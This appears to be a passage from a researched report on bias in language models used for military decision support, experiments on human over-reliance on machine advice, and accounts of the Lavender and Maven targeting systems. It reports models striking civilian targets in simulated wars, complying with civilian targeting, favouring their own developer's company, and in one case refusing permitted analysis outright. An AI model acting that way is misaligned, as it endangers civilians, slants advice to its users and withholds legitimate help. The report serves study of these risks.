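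The same study also asked the models directly which of two permanent members was more irresponsible. They picked Russia and the United States most often and rarely picked Britain or France. The researchers then had the models rank the five countries by their association with keywords such as chemical weapons, and scored whether the models' reasons were positive or negative. In that test the United States scored well overall, while Russia and China scored negatively for every model and every topic. The models leaned against the United States in one test and towards it in the other, so a claim that a model "favours the West" is incomplete without the name of the test.

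Two models that reason step by step before answering, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, generally predicted the votes better than the ordinary models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 67 out of 100 for matching China's votes, while GPT-4o-mini scored 28. The researchers tried to improve the ordinary models by giving them similar past resolutions, having them practise voting, and showing them the real votes and speeches. GPT-4o-mini's score for Russia rose from 41 to 59, but Llama's fell from 72 to 54, so an integrator cannot assume that a correction that worked on one model will work on another.

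In a follow-up from October 2026, *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, Choi, Choi and Jang distinguish two standards for an unbiased model, matching reality and treating countries equally. A model that expects more vetoes from Russia than from France departs from equal treatment but may describe reality correctly. They choose reality as their standard for countries, which suits a model that makes predictions. Whether a model that gives advice should treat states equally is a moral question, which a later section discusses.

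Their five tests covered GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3, a small Mistral model and Qwen3-30B. Overall, the models placed China and Russia too far towards the opposing side and the three Western members too far towards the supportive side. However, it is hard to establish the correct answer to a question such as which country is more uncooperative. The researchers built a reference ranking from votes, with half a point for a vote in favour, nothing for an abstention and minus one for a vote against, and then adjusted it for drafts that a country had helped to write. China, which often abstains, ranks first of the five on maintaining peace and security. Much of the measured bias against China is the gap between the models' answers and this ranking, so penalising abstentions would reduce it.

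Another weakness is that one of the tests may count reasonable guesses as bias. Choi and colleagues took resolutions that the Security Council had adopted, told the models that a veto had blocked them, and asked which member had probably cast it. The Mistral model named Russia for 584 of about 654 resolutions, and the researchers count every such answer as bias because no member had vetoed them. But Russia voted against more of the 66 failed drafts than any other permanent member did, so a person forced to guess might also name Russia. Surprisingly, GPT-4o-mini named the United States most often.

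### Tests with fictional countries and newer models

*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) combines the name swap with fictional countries. The researchers tested seven models from 2025 and 2026 that anyone can download, including Google's Gemma 4, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Alibaba's Qwen3.5. Their 61 scenarios describe one state violating international law against another, for example through war crimes or acts of aggression. The models had to classify the act, rate its severity, defend the aggressor or defend the target. The researchers then reversed the two countries and asked again, which gave 5,600 pairs of prompts. Another language model scored the differences between paired answers from 0 to 15, and the researchers checked its scores against those of human readers and a second model.

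Half of the 32 country pairs were rivals, either in armed conflict, like Russia and Ukraine, or in serious tension, like China and the United States. The other half were controls, including invented countries and peaceful pairs such as France and Germany. Every model treated the rivals less evenly than the controls. The difference ranged from 0.50 points for Gemma 4 to 2.11 for the smaller Qwen3.5 model.

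As a second control, the researchers reworded only the opening sentence of the prompt and kept the countries the same. This alone changed the answers considerably. Swapping the countries added a further 1.24 points for rivals and 0.57 for the controls, so rivalry accounts on average for about two thirds of a point on a 15-point scale. The effect is consistent but modest, and a test without these controls would have greatly exaggerated it.

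The models treated some pairs much less evenly than others. China and Taiwan received the least even treatment, followed by Russia and Ukraine, while Ethiopia and Eritrea received the most even. Abboud and colleagues suggest that prominent conflicts may appear more often in training data or trigger developers' safeguards. In 22.3% of the rival pairs, the smaller Qwen3.5 model dismissed a scenario as factually wrong when one country was the aggressor but accepted it when the roles were reversed. This could matter more for military planning than slanted wording, because an officer would get an analysis of one side's possible attack but not the other's.

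A low score is not always a good sign. The larger GPT-OSS model had the lowest score for rivals partly because it often refused to answer both versions, which treated the countries alike without helping with either.

The test concerns legal analysis, so it is more directly relevant to a military lawyer's work than to a commander's choice to use force. Abboud and colleagues switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could and otherwise kept it low. An army that leaves reasoning on might see less country bias, since reasoning models did better on the Security Council votes, but they did not measure this.

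*Geopolitical alignment* (2026) tests a situation closer to ordinary staff work, in which a brief often lists who supports each option. The researchers kept a policy the same and randomly changed which foreign actor supported it. Google's Gemini heavily penalized policies depending on their supporter, even when the policy was economic. An officer who asked for a ranking of options could therefore get a different order because of a supporter's name, even if the options were the same.

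### Simulated wars

In 2024 Rivera and colleagues tested how language models behave as a crisis develops, which a single question cannot show. They had models control eight nations in simulated crises and scored how far each model escalated. The models they tested are now several generations old, so the study's lasting contribution is its method and open-source code, which later researchers have adapted.

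Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute ran 90 simulated wars for *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, published in October 2025. He used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 for 30 wars each. In each war, one model controlled all six nations for 14 turns, and each nation could take up to three actions per turn from a list of 30. The list included diplomacy and 15 kinds of strike. Five were against military targets, five against dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, and five against civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp.

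Llama attacked at least one civilian target in 66.7% of its simulated wars, GPT-4o in about a third, and Gemini in 16.7%. These figures are rough because each model fought only 30 wars. Gemini's rate is based on attacks in five wars, which is compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 34%. But the gap between Gemini and Llama is too large to attribute to chance.

The rates also depend on whether strikes are counted per war or per action. Six nations with three actions in each of 14 turns can take 252 actions in a war. Llama averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per war and Gemini 0.90, so if the nations used all their actions, these strikes made up about 1.4% and 0.4% of the total. Both models might have seemed fairly safe in a test of single decisions, even though a rare choice becomes likely over a whole war.

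The models also became more destructive as the wars went on. Drinkall gave each civilian or dual-use strike an expected death toll, based on three real attacks of the same kind. The average rose from 16.5 deaths per strike in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. These numbers are useful for comparing models and turns, but they do not predict real casualties.

To test for regional bias, Drinkall set the same crisis in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. Region had no significant effect on the number of civilian strikes, but it did affect strikes on dual-use targets. Compared with the South China Sea, Gemini ordered 1.82 times as many of these strikes in the Middle East and 1.56 times as many in Eastern Europe. Llama ordered 1.48 times as many in Eastern Europe as in the South China Sea. GPT-4o showed no significant regional difference. Some of the variation may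 be realistic, since a war at sea involves fewer dual-use targets such as bridges and railway stations.

The choice of model therefore mattered more than the region. This does not rule out country bias, because Drinkall left the nations unnamed to isolate the effect of region. Each combination of model and region also had only ten wars, too few to detect a moderate difference reliably.

Drinkall acknowledges that a list in which half the actions are strikes may have encouraged violence. He had no human players for comparison, so the results cannot show whether officers with the same list would have done better. Developers have since released successors to all three models. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that current models usually complied when asked to find people and targets in drone and satellite images, and often targeted civilians.

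### Loyalty to a company or a country

A model may also favour the company that made it. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested 21 models from seven companies on 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 prompts. They published their plan before running the experiment, which makes it harder to pick a convenient result afterwards.

The researchers tested whether each company's models treated that company more favourably, relative to other companies, than other models did. They compared models in this way because one company's scandals may be milder than another's. They found strong evidence of favouritism for xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI, and none for Alibaba, Meta or Google. xAI's models scored 0.15 on a scale where 0 means no partiality and 1 means that a model is entirely favourable about its own company and entirely unfavourable about the rest.

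This kind of bias is almost impossible to see in a single answer, and appears only when someone compares thousands of them. In one example, Claude read about a customer who had waited more than a month for Anthropic to fix a billing problem, and advised the user not to change anything significant about the relationship with the company. That advice is sensible when read on its own.

The finding matters for military use because armed forces might ask a model to compare suppliers, or to summarise an incident in which its own developer's software had failed. Finke and Casper tested news stories, not procurement files or accident reports, so the size of the effect in those tasks is unknown. They also did not establish whether the companies trained the behaviour in deliberately, caused it by accident, or neither. The newest models they tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were recent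 when they drew up their list in April 2026, but successors have since appeared. An army could reduce the problem cheaply by having another company's model do such comparisons.

Favouring the developer's home country would be more serious. If models did this, American and Chinese models should lean in opposite directions, so *PowerBench* separates the two groups. The older tests provide little evidence of such favouritism. Alibaba's Qwen2 recommended force to the United States more readily than to China, as the American models did. On the Security Council questions, Alibaba's models rated China harshly when asked to judge it directly, but when they voted as China, they were more cooperative than China really was.

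Abboud and colleagues found that both of the newer Qwen3.5 models were much less even-handed in scenarios involving China than in other rivalries, a difference that the other models barely showed. This may reflect the developer's training choices, but an uneven score alone does not show which country benefits. A later section covers American government evaluations of Chinese models, which consider the question from a buyer's perspective.

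### Wording, right answers and access

All these results depend partly on how the researchers phrased their questions. Adding a third option made Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers less warlike, and a new opening sentence alone changed the answers in the legal scenarios. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier wargame study in which prompts with nearly the same meaning led to inconsistent military recommendations. Jensen and colleagues tested only in English, as did Abboud and colleagues, so a headquarters working in French or Korean could get different results from the same models. An integrator adds standing instructions to a model and connects it to military data, and either could change the answers more than a new opening sentence does.

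The lack of agreed right answers is a problem mainly for advice about whether to use force. Testers can check answers about votes against the voting record, and a model that bombs a hospital for no military reason has plainly chosen wrongly. In the border dispute, however, experts could defend either option. The name-swap test partly avoids this problem, because inconsistency can be a fault even when nobody knows the right answer. But a model that recommended war to every country in every scenario would pass, so testers also have to report how often the model recommends force, not just how much its advice changes with the country's name. Jensen and colleagues suggest giving the same scenarios to scholars and foreign policy professionals. Their answers would show the range of reasonable advice, though these experts might share some of the models' biases.

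Outside researchers cannot test the model versions that armed forces use. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* lists versions of Claude and GPT-4o cleared for classified American networks, as well as Defense Llama. Further training on military doctrine could remove or strengthen a model's tendency to favour force, and could make the model refuse less often. Drinkall thinks the risks he found may well survive such retraining, because developers struggle to make a model unlearn harmful associations. His view is plausible, but he tested only public models.

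An armed force has access that researchers lack, so it could run the name-swap test on its own system, with the integrator's instructions and data in place, and repeat it after every update. CSIS and Scale AI described how they built their scenarios but withheld the full set to keep it out of future models' training data. A defence ministry could likewise publish its method and the size of the gaps it finds while keeping the scenarios secret.

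## Experiments on people who receive machine advice

A decision-support system's output causes harm only when a person acts on it, so the damage a biased system does depends partly on how often its users accept bad advice. Psychologists can measure this in experiments.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a paper on how researchers measure people's use of AI advice, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Testers have to count both, because someone who always agrees with an accurate machine will score well without checking anything.

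Both trusting machine advice too much and trusting it too little have contributed to deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 that killed three people. Errors in the Patriot missile's automated tracking and identification contributed to the accidents, as did an established practice of defaulting to its automated settings. In 1988, an American warship shot down Iran Air 655. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's combat system correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The ship's confusing displays may have given them a reason to distrust it.

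### How errors get past a reviewer

The number of wrong alerts that a reviewer approves is the number of alerts, times the share that are wrong, times the share of wrong alerts the reviewer approves. In an example with invented rates, a system sends 1,000 alerts about people in the north of a country and 1,000 about people in the south. In the north 10% of the alerts are wrong, and in the south, where the system has poorer data, 30% are. In both areas, the reviewer approves 95% of the correct alerts. The reviewer also approves 30% of the wrong alerts when there is enough time, and 80% when in a hurry.

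| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong alerts | 100 | 300 |
| Wrong alerts approved after careful review | 30 | 90 |
| Their share of all approvals | 3% | 12% |
| Wrong alerts approved after hurried review | 80 | 240 |
| Their share of all approvals | 9% | 27% |

A careful, even-handed reviewer prevents most of the errors in both areas but still wrongly approves three times as many alerts in the south as in the north, so review reduces the harm from the system's bias without correcting it. If the reviewer has the same bias against southerners as the system, and so approves half of the wrong alerts there, the south has 150 wrongful approvals, five times as many as the north.

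Reviewers often hurry because they have too many alerts to check. If the system starts sending the same staff 2,000 alerts about the north, and their careful review becomes hurried, wrongful approvals there rise from 30 to 160 even though the system is as accurate as before. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, imagines a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day. The same staff would have less than 1% of the time they previously had for each target. Reports of very short reviews in Gaza, which the next section examines, are relevant to reviewers' acceptance rate. A check too short to catch anything would also hardly satisfy the duty to take precautions.

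A more accurate system does not always solve the problem. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If engineers halved the northern error rate to 5%, but the reviewer, now used to good advice, approved 60% of wrong alerts instead of 30%, the army would still approve 30 wrong alerts.

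### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten timed rounds. In the first five timed rounds, which were easier, they had 10 seconds and the aircraft was partly obscured but still identifiable. In the five harder rounds, they had 7 seconds and one identifying feature was completely hidden. After each answer, participants usually received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers varied at random whether the advice was correct, and also varied whether they described the adviser as having had "extensive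 testing and training" or as still in testing.

Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from an algorithm, the rate varied with their knowledge and use of AI. It was an estimated 20% for people with the least background, rose to a peak of 25%, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn had predicted this curve. They attribute it to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. But the differences are modest, and few participants were near the top of the scale. Only 25 people in the sample fully answered both quiz questions about AI.

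Confidence mattered too. After advice from an algorithm, people who had got every practice round wrong changed their answers more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for people who had got every round right. People switched three to four percentage points more often in harder rounds, but those rounds both gave them less time and made the aircraft harder to see, so the result does not isolate the effect of time pressure. When the researchers described the adviser as well tested, people deferred most to a human, but when they described it as still in testing, people deferred more to an algorithm.

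Participants who changed their answers were not necessarily showing automation bias, because the advice was often right. On average, they identified 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing. People who can barely tell the aircraft apart have good reason to listen to an adviser who has supposedly had extensive training. The study is therefore better evidence about who changes their mind than about who does so too readily.

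### Cadets at West Point

Lauren Kahn, Michael Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin used the same test in *What is Human in Judgment?* to compare future officers with civilians. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 236 completed the survey. The civilians were 702 people from the nine-country sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

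To measure automation bias, the researchers used only the easier rounds, in which a participant could confirm the right answer by comparing the aircraft with a guide. Civilians switched to an algorithm's wrong answer in 9.0% of these rounds and cadets in 3.9%. These percentages appear to include rounds in which the algorithm was right. Looking only at wrong advice and adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and AI background, the researchers estimated that civilians followed it 18.2% of the time and cadets 8.3%. By both measures, cadets made this mistake less than half as often as civilians. The cadet figure is based on only 20 mistakes, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance.

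Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers called the adviser well tested, but the description made almost no difference to the civilians. Neither group responded significantly differently to advice from algorithms than to advice from human analysts. In their stated opinions, cadets were more enthusiastic than civilians about AI's uses but more doubtful that it is more accurate than people.

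The paper reports no difference in algorithm aversion. Civilians rejected correct advice in 45.1% of rounds and cadets in 44.4%, far more often than either group accepted wrong advice. This comparison is weak because the researchers say they selected rounds in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer, but their totals of 1,592 and 516 rounds are about as large as the number of all easy rounds with an algorithm's advice. The advice was correct in only about half of those, so a rate of 45% would mean that people rejected roughly nine in ten correct recommendations. More probably, the count includes people who had already answered correctly and kept their answer when the algorithm agreed, which isn't distrust. The experiment therefore doesn't show how averse either group was.

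Kahn and colleagues think that military education, including lessons on AI, may explain the cadets' lower rate of automation bias, though they say they cannot prove it. In their analysis, however, background in AI did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice. Selection may also explain some of the difference, since West Point chooses its students. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right and the civilians 52%. The analysis adjusted for this gap, but people who are good at a task may differ in other ways. The civilians, most of whom were not American, answered in 2022, three years before the cadets.

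### Random advice about whom to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much more deference. They told participants that they were flying an armed drone over 12 places, some occupied by enemies and some by civilians, and showed them pictures of children and of the damage a drone strike does. At each place, participants saw eight aerial photographs for 650 milliseconds each, all marked with a symbol for "enemy" or "ally". One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall the symbol and then decide whether to fire a missile.

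Participants gave a first answer, received a robot's opinion, and then gave a final answer. The robot had introduced itself as fallible and said that the decision was the participant's. It agreed or disagreed at random, each half the time. The first experiment had 135 students, and the second had 423 American adults who took part online.

| | Students | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
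| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Decisions to fire or withdraw reversed when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

When the robot agreed, almost everyone kept their first answer, so the loss of accuracy across all rounds was probably about half the loss shown in the table, or roughly 10 percentage points. That is still a large drop for advice that contained no information.

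The robot's appearance hardly mattered. Students deferred about equally to a life-sized robot in the room and to its image on a screen. Online participants changed 67.9% of their answers when a talking humanoid disputed them, and 65.1% when the robot was a box with cameras that gave its verdict in text. Participants' opinions of the robot and of themselves mattered more. Those who thought the robot more intelligent followed it more often. On a five-point scale, the online group rated the robot's ability at this task 3.78 and their own 2.85. People who kept their answers when the robot disagreed had initially been about 66% confident, while those who changed them had been about 50% confident.

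The design encouraged participants to defer to the advice. The photograph no longer showed the symbol, so they had nothing to check the advice against, and they never learned whether their answers were right. A drone operator can usually look again, but an officer who sees only a score calculated from phone records is closer to the participants' position, because the score doesn't show whether two people share a handset.

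Holbrook and colleagues also found that people gave up an "enemy" answer more readily than an "ally" answer. In both experiments, the odds of reversing the decision about the missile were roughly twice as high when the person had first answered "enemy". If officers behave the same way, they will resist a machine more when it mistakes a civilian for a fighter than when it mistakes a fighter for a civilian. That would give civilians some protection, though people in these experiments still accepted many false alarms.

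### Soldiers who discounted the machine

Two studies with military participants found no such deference. The larger is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky. Its abstract, which the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) reprints in *AI for Military Support*, says they built a close replica of a real targeting aid and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. The abstract reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Shereshevsky says participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software. He also stresses that this is one study with clear limitations.

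The Israeli result shows which source people preferred, and it suggests that the acceptance rate in the earlier calculation is lower for machine advice than for human advice. It doesn't show how much wrong advice gets through or whether people approved too many strikes, because a person can trust software less than a colleague and still accept most of its mistakes.

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues varied the accuracy of the software. In August and September 2024, 81 Australian officer cadets each watched 12 film clips of about 20 seconds while controlling a simulated gun with a mouse. In each clip a stranger, who might carry a gun, a camera or a phone, approached or walked past a friendly soldier. The cadets' orders allowed them to fire only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some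 clips had boxes and labels of the kind that recognition software adds to video, and some of the labels were wrong.

Neither correct nor incorrect labels had a statistically significant effect on whether cadets made the right decision, but the object the stranger carried did. In one set of clips, cadets did much worse when the stranger had a camera rather than a rifle, meaning they too often shot someone they should have spared. Correct labels did not reliably prevent this. However, with only 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of the labels.

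The Australian cadets could see the stranger, while Holbrook's participants had to rely on memory. This probably explains much of the difference, and it fits the finding in both the nine-country study and Holbrook's experiments that people who trust their own judgement change it less often. The researchers had also warned the cadets that the labels might be wrong. If seeing something directly makes people less dependent on the machine, officers should be better at noticing when software mislabels a camera than when it misreads a pattern of phone calls.

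People may resist a machine's moral advice more than its factual advice. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military dilemmas, found that people who received a robot's advice often doubted its moral authority. One participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None reported following the advice blindly. These self-reports are weaker evidence than a count of changed answers, because people may defer without noticing or admitting it.

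### Training, warnings and explanations

Armies often propose training as the remedy for automation bias. The West Point comparison is encouraging, but the researchers did not assign anyone to receive training, so the comparison cannot separate what the academy taught from the kind of student it admits. In the nine-country study, people who did badly in the practice rounds made better use of an algorithm if they had more background in AI, with accuracy rising from about 50% to nearly 70%. But people choose how much they learn about AI, and those who learn more may already be more careful.

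A general warning is easy to give, but the results so far are mixed. In Holbrook's experiment, the robot told participants that it could be wrong, and most of them still deferred to it. The Australian cadets received a warning and ignored the labels, including the correct ones. Neither experiment had a comparison group without the warning, so neither measured the warning's effect.

Describing an adviser as well tested raised switching by less than two percentage points in the full nine-country sample, but nearly doubled the rate among the West Point cadets. Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response as a sign of well-judged trust. However, the researchers chose at random whether each adviser was right, so the well-tested adviser was no more accurate than the untested one, and the cadets were responding to a claim about quality. Trusting such claims would benefit an army only if what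 the developer and integrator claimed was true for the place where it used the system. A single overall rating could lead officers to trust alerts from the district where the system performs worst. None of the descriptions told participants how uncertain the algorithm was about a particular aircraft, so the experiment provides little evidence about displays that do.

Explanations can increase acceptance of machine advice. In the Israeli study, more detailed information removed the gap in acceptance between human and machine advice and, according to the abstract, led to more thoughtful evaluation. Greater acceptance helps when the recommendation is right, but a plausible explanation could also lead people to accept a wrong one. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti as showing that the most useful designs make people check the output independently, while explanations that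 are simplistic or demand too much mental effort can increase misplaced trust.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the advice, or showing it only on request. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced excessive trust in AI, but the task was planning healthy meals. Holbrook and colleagues' own results give a reason for caution about simply requiring people to answer first. Every participant had to do so before hearing the robot, and most still abandoned their answer when the robot disagreed.

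A second reviewer could catch what the first one missed. In the invented northern area, 30 wrong alerts pass careful review, and a second reviewer who independently accepted 30% of them would let 9 through. If the second reviewer saw the first one's approval and accepted 80%, 24 would get through. In the aircraft, drone and Australian experiments, one person decided alone, so they provide no evidence about which figure is closer to practice.

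### What a simulation leaves out

No lives depended on the decisions in these experiments. Holbrook's participants reported taking the task seriously, and they were more reluctant to change an identification from ally to enemy than the reverse, which supports their account. But they weren't tired or under fire, and no superior was waiting for an answer. The West Point cadets received bonus points worth 0.1% of their course grade. Real stakes might make people more careful, but they might also make an officer glad to share the blame with a machine, a possibility that Dobos and colleagues call "moral buffering".

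Most participants were civilians, students or cadets. The Israeli study recruited military personnel, but that is a much wider group than the people who approve targets. Experienced targeting staff may know their system's weaknesses, or may have seen it succeed so often that they have stopped looking for them. Kahn and colleagues also point out that if an organisation instructs staff, through its standard procedures, to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the organisation causes the resulting errors, which would occur even if no individual had any automation bias.

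The aircraft experiments also measured only what people do with advice they receive, so they could not test errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine raised no alert. A biased system can cause this kind of error when it overlooks civilians. An officer who is good at rejecting wrong alerts may still approve a strike because the system raised no alert about those civilians.

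The largest gap is that these experiments do not show whether people check a machine's claims about one group less carefully than its claims about another. In the aircraft and drone experiments, the researchers made the advice wrong at random, so its errors did not fall more heavily on any group or country. The Australian study comes closest, because it varied the sex of the stranger in one set of clips. Cadets made the right decision more often when the stranger was a man, whether or not the software had labelled the scene. This suggests that reviewers may have biases of their own.

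Researchers could test whether human review adds to a system's bias by adapting the name-swap test to people. They would give officers the same false alert and supporting evidence, changing only the suspect's ethnic group or country of residence. If officers approved 30% of the false alerts about one group and 50% of those about another, their review would be adding to the system's bias.

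## Reports from the wars in Gaza and Iran

Reports from wars reflect pressures that experiments leave out, but armies keep most of the records secret, and the people who describe how targeting worked usually do so anonymously. The reports are especially detailed about Israel's use of a system called Lavender in Gaza after October 2023 and the American use of the Maven Smart System against Iran in 2026. In both cases, officials have confirmed much less than unnamed sources have told journalists.

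### What officers said about Lavender

Nearly all public knowledge of Lavender comes from one investigation. In *‘Lavender’*, Abraham (2024) reported six Israeli intelligence officers' accounts of the early part of the war, identifying each officer only by an initial. The article appeared in +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call, which also shared the accounts with the Guardian. Fortune (2024), The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) and many other outlets then repeated the claims, but their articles rely on the same six people and so add no independent evidence.

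According to these officers, Lavender analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It scored almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The army had trained it on known operatives to find people who shared their characteristics. A 2021 book on combining human and artificial intelligence gives examples of such characteristics, including belonging to a messaging group with a known militant and changing phones every few months. Abraham identified the book's pseudonymous author as the commander of the intelligence unit 8200. Both characteristics are proxies of the kind described earlier, and a displaced family might well change its phones and address several times in a year.

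+972 Magazine reported that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. At first, the army used it only as one aid among others. Officers said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of its results by hand and found that about 90% of the people marked belonged to Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt the lists without studying the intelligence behind them.

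If one in ten entries on the whole list was wrong, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people, or 0.16% of Gaza's population. The officers said it had mistakenly marked police and civil defence workers whose communications resembled those of militants, people who shared a name with an operative, and people using a phone that had once belonged to one.

The 10% figure is also uncertain because it depends on who counts as an operative. One source said that the training data included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If the staff who checked the sample used the same broad definition, they would have counted such people as correct results. The sample was also taken from the list at one moment. Sources said that the army sometimes lowered the score needed for a strike when it ran short of targets, and a lower threshold would normally raise the share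 of mistakes.

### Twenty seconds and a check of sex

One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike. At that pace, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days. The officer used the time mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The army believed that the armed groups had no women in their military wings, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake.

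This check can find only one kind of false positive, a woman wrongly marked as a target. If 900 of 1,000 wrongly marked people are men, checking their sex removes the 100 women and leaves the 900 men marked. It also makes the reviewer feel that they have confirmed something, although about half the population would pass. The check made a civilian's protection depend on sex, much as the older assumption that men of a certain age are lawful targets did. It did not protect women from dying in strikes on male relatives.

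Those strikes often hit homes. According to The Conversation, a second system, called Where's Daddy?, tracked people marked by Lavender and alerted the army when they returned home. Abraham told Democracy Now! that the army had designed it to find people at home at night with their families. A third system, Habsora (the Gospel), proposed buildings rather than people as targets.

The officers also said the army had set limits on how many civilians a strike could kill. Nordot, relaying the investigation, gives the limit as 15 or 20 civilians for a strike on a low-ranking member of Hamas and as many as 100 for a strike on a commander. These limits are a form of the casualty cut-off values that Dorsey describes.

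These limits could affect the death toll much more than the error rate does. If the army carried out 100 strikes on low-ranking suspects, each with a limit of 15 bystanders, a 10% error rate would mean that 10 of the targets were wrongly listed, while the limit would permit up to 1,500 other civilian deaths. If perfect software allowed the army to identify those 10 men and cancel the strikes on them, the remaining 90 strikes could still kill up to 1,350 bystanders within the limit. Actual deaths could be well below these ceilings, or above them if the army undercounted the people in a building.

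### The Israeli military's reply

The Israeli military denied the central claim on the day the investigation appeared. The Washington Times (2024) quotes its statement that it does not use an AI system "that identifies terrorist operatives". A longer version published by the Guardian, *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. According to the statement, the database is not a list of people the army may attack, analysts must examine each target independently, and officers assess the expected civilian harm of each strike. Four days later, military spokesman Nadav Shoshani defended using Lavender to collect and analyse information, according to UPI (2024).

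The military has confirmed that Lavender exists and that analysts used it. It denies that the software predicted who was a militant and that officers accepted its results without proper checks. Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, tries to reconcile the two accounts. Part of the disagreement may be about words, since a database can store a score that another program has calculated. But whether analysts examined each person independently is a question of fact. The military's instructions may have required this examination while officers skipped it in the first weeks of the war, in which case the military's statement would accurately describe its rules but not what officers did.

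The officers' account is detailed, and several described their own part in conduct that might be criminal, which people rarely invent. But each may have seen only part of the process, and the 20-second figure comes from one officer. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that nobody can fully judge the claims without access to the military's systems, but that the evidence points to a greater concern with speed than with accuracy. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that Lavender, the two related systems and a tool for monitoring evacuations used faulty data and inexact approximations. This supports the officers' description of the software's weaknesses, but it does not show how long anyone spent reviewing a name.

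### Lavender's scores and the commanders' settings

If the officers' account is accurate, people made most of the important choices. The table sets each reported choice beside the military's reply.

| Reported choice | Who made it | The military's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Who counted as an operative in the training data | Army staff | No AI system predicts who is a terrorist |
| Each resident's score | The software | No AI system predicts who is a terrorist |
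| The score that led to a strike | Commanders | The database is not a list of people to attack |
| Accepting about 10% errors | Commanders | Analysts verify every target independently |
| Checking little except the target's sex | Commanders set the rule and officers applied it | Analysts verify every target independently |
| Striking people at home | Commanders, using the software's alerts | There was no policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes |
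| Allowing 15 or 20 civilian deaths per low-ranking target | Commanders | Officers assess each strike individually |

The software ranked people, and a different model might have ranked them differently. Commanders set the cutoff score, which determined how many people were above it. An army could have used the same scores to decide whom its analysts should study next, and investigated at length before any strike. It could also have applied the reported casualty limits to a list analysts had written by hand.

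*Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare* (Goodfriend, 2024) cites experts who hold senior commanders and the technology companies that supply them responsible. They are right, but the software probably also influenced what commanders found acceptable. A list of 37,000 people made it practical to have a policy on how many bystanders to risk for each low-ranking suspect. Analysts working by hand would have needed far longer to name that many people, so the question might hardly have arisen.

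### Maven and Claude in the Iran campaign

The Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google was an early partner but left in 2018, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Palantir is now the system's integrator. Its platform combines satellite images, radar, reports from human sources and other data on one screen, where officers can plan a strike in minutes instead of hours or days. According to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, it can also suggest targets and help rank them, choose munitions and calculate the fuel a mission needs.

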